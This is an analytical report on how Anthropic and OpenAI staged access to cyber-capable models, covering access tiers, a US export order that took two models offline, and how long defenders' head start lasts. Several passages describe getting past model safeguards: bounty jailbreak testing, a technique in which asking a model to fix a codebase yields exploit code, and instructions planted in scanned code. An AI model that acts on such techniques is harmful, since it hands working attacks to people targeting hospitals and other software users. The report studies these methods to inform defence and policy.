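A released patch helps only the people who install it, and some may not know they need it. A hospital, for example, may not know that its X-ray viewer contains an old copy of a library. Pat Opet, JPMorgan Chase's security chief, wants Akrites to measure its success by how many systems receive a fix. The patch counts from Anthropic (629) and Trail of Bits (472) do not measure this.

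Anthropic advises software makers to make updates as easy as possible and to be more persistent with users who haven't installed them. It also recommends protections that don't depend on a particular patch, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed logs that help staff notice a break-in.

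## When is access widened or withdrawn, and who decides?

Anthropic and OpenAI have made nearly every decision to widen access themselves. Both tied further access to better safeguards, but neither defined in its announcements how good the safeguards had to be, so participants could not tell when access would next widen. The main exception was a withdrawal in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in response to a US government order.

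### Anthropic's path from partners to tiers

In April Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners to give defenders a head start, citing the thousands of zero-days the model had found. It said it would not release models of this class to everyone until it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It did not specify how reliable these safeguards had to be or who would judge them.

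By its own account, Anthropic still had no such safeguards on 2 June. A week later it said its safeguards were robust enough for a general release and launched Fable 5 with cyber work blocked, so the public could use the model for other tasks.

Anthropic published several test results with the release. Outside testers working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 harmful one-off requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule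 out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch anyone using them.

These tests are reasonable evidence that Fable 5 was hard to misuse. However, Anthropic had published no pass mark, so nobody outside the company could say whether the Institute's progress should have delayed the release. Anthropic also reported that the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. Security teams can learn little from that average, because most sessions have nothing to do with security.

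Vetted defenders could not yet apply for the unblocked version in June. Anthropic was working on a way for them to do so, but Dianne Penn, its product manager, gave no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic took the next step on 21 August, when it introduced output-only access to Mythos 5. It wanted to reach more defenders without adding much risk. It supported this step with an argument about where the risk lies, but published no test results in the announcement.

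Anthropic also said in August that it would widen access to Mythos through its verification programme, and it opened the three tiers about six weeks later. It said it did this so that security teams could apply for the level of access that suited their work. Its evidence included the test of fifty simulated attacks, which showed what the filters stop at each level but could not show whether the vetting keeps dangerous applicants out.

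Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A participant that serves customers without approval can lose its place. If an organisation using the two higher tiers through Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

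### OpenAI's release of Astra

OpenAI defined in advance when a model's cyber abilities would require tighter controls. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy, has a "Critical" level for models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then in development. By September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met it.

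The evidence Forlini describes includes a test built around 20 severe vulnerabilities, in which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. OpenAI ran the test and interpreted the result, but outsiders could at least see which written rule it was applying.

There was no comparable rule for widening access. OpenAI planned to first give a group of testers Astra's advanced cyber abilities, then extend them through Daybreak Blue to expand defensive use. Its condition for widening access was "the right calibration", which it could interpret as it liked.

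The public got the model itself much sooner. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, a limited set of Daybreak organisations had it on 3 September, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days. Only the testers had access to the most powerful cyber abilities. OpenAI's evidence for the public version included the test in which Astra refused more requests than Sol.

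Almost three months later, Blue alone still gave no extra cyber access to Astra, although OpenAI had named it as the next step.

Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and OpenAI likewise loosens Astra's safeguards for approved users. The companies differed most in timing. Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from the public and released a filtered successor two months later, while OpenAI started the restricted and public releases of Astra in the same week.

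### Why output-only access is safer

Suppose a company that makes hospital software uses Claude Security. An employee selects a repository, and Mythos 5 scans it in the background. For each finding, the employee sees the type of flaw, a suggested fix and ratings for severity and confidence. The employee can't tell Mythos 5 to write an attack that uses the flaw. If they open Claude Code to apply the fix, they get only the models their company already had.

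Offering the model only through a tool that controls its prompts removes the easiest way to misuse it, since jailbreaks usually depend on choosing the words the model receives. The output is also easier to check, because a tool that should return only patches can reject anything else, whereas a general chat filter has to judge every kind of answer.

The findings are still dual use. An attacker who scanned someone else's code would get a list of places to attack and could ask another model to write the exploits. Even a patch can reveal the flaw it repairs. The tool is meant for code the customer owns, but Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it checks ownership, and a copy of an open-source library looks much the same in anyone's repository.

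An attacker might also plant instructions in the code that the model reads, and these could perhaps steer the model even though the user can't. Anthropic and its partners have measures to keep the model within its assigned task, though the announcement gives no details or failure rates.

Through its partner programme, OpenAI also lets approved firms put its cyber models into security products and managed services. Axios names Accenture and IBM among these firms. How far a customer can steer the model then depends on what the partner builds. An attacker could also gain access through the partner's staff or computers.

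### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people outside the programme gained access to the model, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access more than two weeks later.

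Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but offered no evidence except that a casual group had done so. His first point is stronger, since every new participant brings more employees and accounts to protect. But the weak point here was a supplier to Anthropic, so vetting participants carefully would not have been enough to prevent the leak.

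### The government order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that both models would go offline for all customers. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

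The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had earlier described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

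Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters he had found no risks beyond those that publicly available models already pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

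On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who had access.

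On the same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them. It said that Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI complied with the request but objected to such government control becoming "the long-term default", and expected to make Sol more widely available within weeks. Because the limit came before release, OpenAI's customers did not lose a model they were already using.

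Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively, DW reported.

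Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The published record does not show that the government had set these conditions before it issued the order.

### A possible rule for the next jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each one on four points:

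- how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same work, and would probably score low on the second too. A jailbreak that let a beginner attack many kinds of system with one copied prompt would score high on all four.

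A scale like this could give developers and officials a shared basis for deciding when to withdraw a model. But the June draft set no cut-off scores, and Anthropic proposed the scale mainly as a guide to how quickly developers should respond. The government could still withdraw a model over a low-scoring jailbreak.

### What happened to participants abroad

Glasswing had expanded abroad ten days before the order. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days.

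American participants began to regain access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, but those abroad did not. Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which American firms would qualify.

It is harder to tell when foreign participants regained access. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick announced on 30 June that exporting the models no longer required a licence. But Anthropic was still working with the government that day to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, both American and foreign. A note dated 1 July says access to both models "is now restored", but doesn't specify for whom. Foreign partners therefore went without Mythos 5 for about 18 days, and possibly longer.

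A partner that had not yet upgraded may have been able to keep working with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said the order affected no other models. Anthropic did not mention this case in its statement.

The order also posed a problem for American firms with foreign staff, because export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A bank in New York would then have to know the citizenship of everyone on its security team. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

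### Should a government have this power?

A developer has commercial reasons to keep a model on sale, while much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Anthropic, for example, had recently filed for a stock market listing. A government may also know about threats that it can't discuss publicly. Anthropic agrees in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser, pointed out that Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos had first alarmed Washington.

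The objections mostly concern how the government used this power. Anthropic wanted a transparent, fair process that was set out in law and based on technical facts. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was choosing "company by company" who could use the newest model, with no law or oversight to guide it.

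Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling a model because of one would stop nearly all releases. The strength of this argument depends on what the weakness lets people do. A narrow jailbreak that let someone disable power stations would justify a recall, but nothing published about the Amazon technique describes anything nearly that serious.

Chatham House added that tighter controls will not fully stop such technology from spreading, and that limiting a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. Shutting out allies and foreign AI safety institutes also makes it harder to gather evidence and prepare for a crisis that affects several countries.

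Nationality is a poor test, especially for defensive work. If a German company finds a flaw in a software library that American hospitals use, its report can protect those hospitals too. Despite these objections, there is still a case for giving the government some power to block a release, but the case for this particular order looks weak on the published evidence, much of which comes from Anthropic.

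### How long is the head start?

These delays matter because staged access is meant to give defenders a lead. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* calls this lead a "defender's window" and announces a $1 billion commitment that includes subsidised model access, training and technical help. How long the window lasts depends on who might catch up.

Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was short. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack about a month after Mythos Preview first did. This was only one test, and an attacker would have to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

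Open-weight models are a better guide to what attackers can use without safeguards. The Institute put two leading ones four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In June, Anthropic forecast slower progress. It expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models in six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

The table compares these gaps with the repair times described earlier. It counts from the day a defender finds the flaw.

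| Repair | Time needed | Done within one month? | Within four months? | Within seven months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's urgent patches to its own code | About 5 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloudflare's other patches | 15 to 20 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A patch from an outside maintainer on the last day of the usual limit | 90 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same patch, plus 45 days for users to install it | 135 days | No | No | Yes |
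| Anthropic's November backlog of open-source reports, at the recent pace | Almost four years | No | No | No |

Even a month can be enough for a well-staffed company to repair its own code. Fixing a flaw in someone else's software may take most of the longer window, and overloaded open-source projects would not catch up under any of these estimates.

The window is also shorter for participants who join later. If the Institute's gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between about 7 August and 7 November. On that estimate, the launch partners had four to seven months from the April announcement, plus the weeks some had already spent with the model. An organisation that joined on 2 June had two to five months, and if it was outside the United States, it lost access to Mythos 5 for at least 18 days of that time. A hospital admitted on the day the October tiers opened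 would have had a month at most, and at the early end of the estimate it would have joined two months after open-weight models had caught up.

These dates are projections. A gap measured across many cyber tasks may understate or overstate the gap for a particular skill, such as chaining several bugs into one attack. Newer restricted models also give their users a new head start on flaws that Mythos Preview would have missed, but they help less with the flaws it could find, which attackers might by then be able to find with open-weight models.

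Finding flaws first also does little to protect users who are slow to install a published fix. Axios reported in June that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw. An attacker with a weaker model might need days, but many hospitals take longer than that to update their computers.

If open-weight models really are only four to seven months behind, a developer that waits six months for better safeguards before admitting smaller defenders may give them almost no head start.
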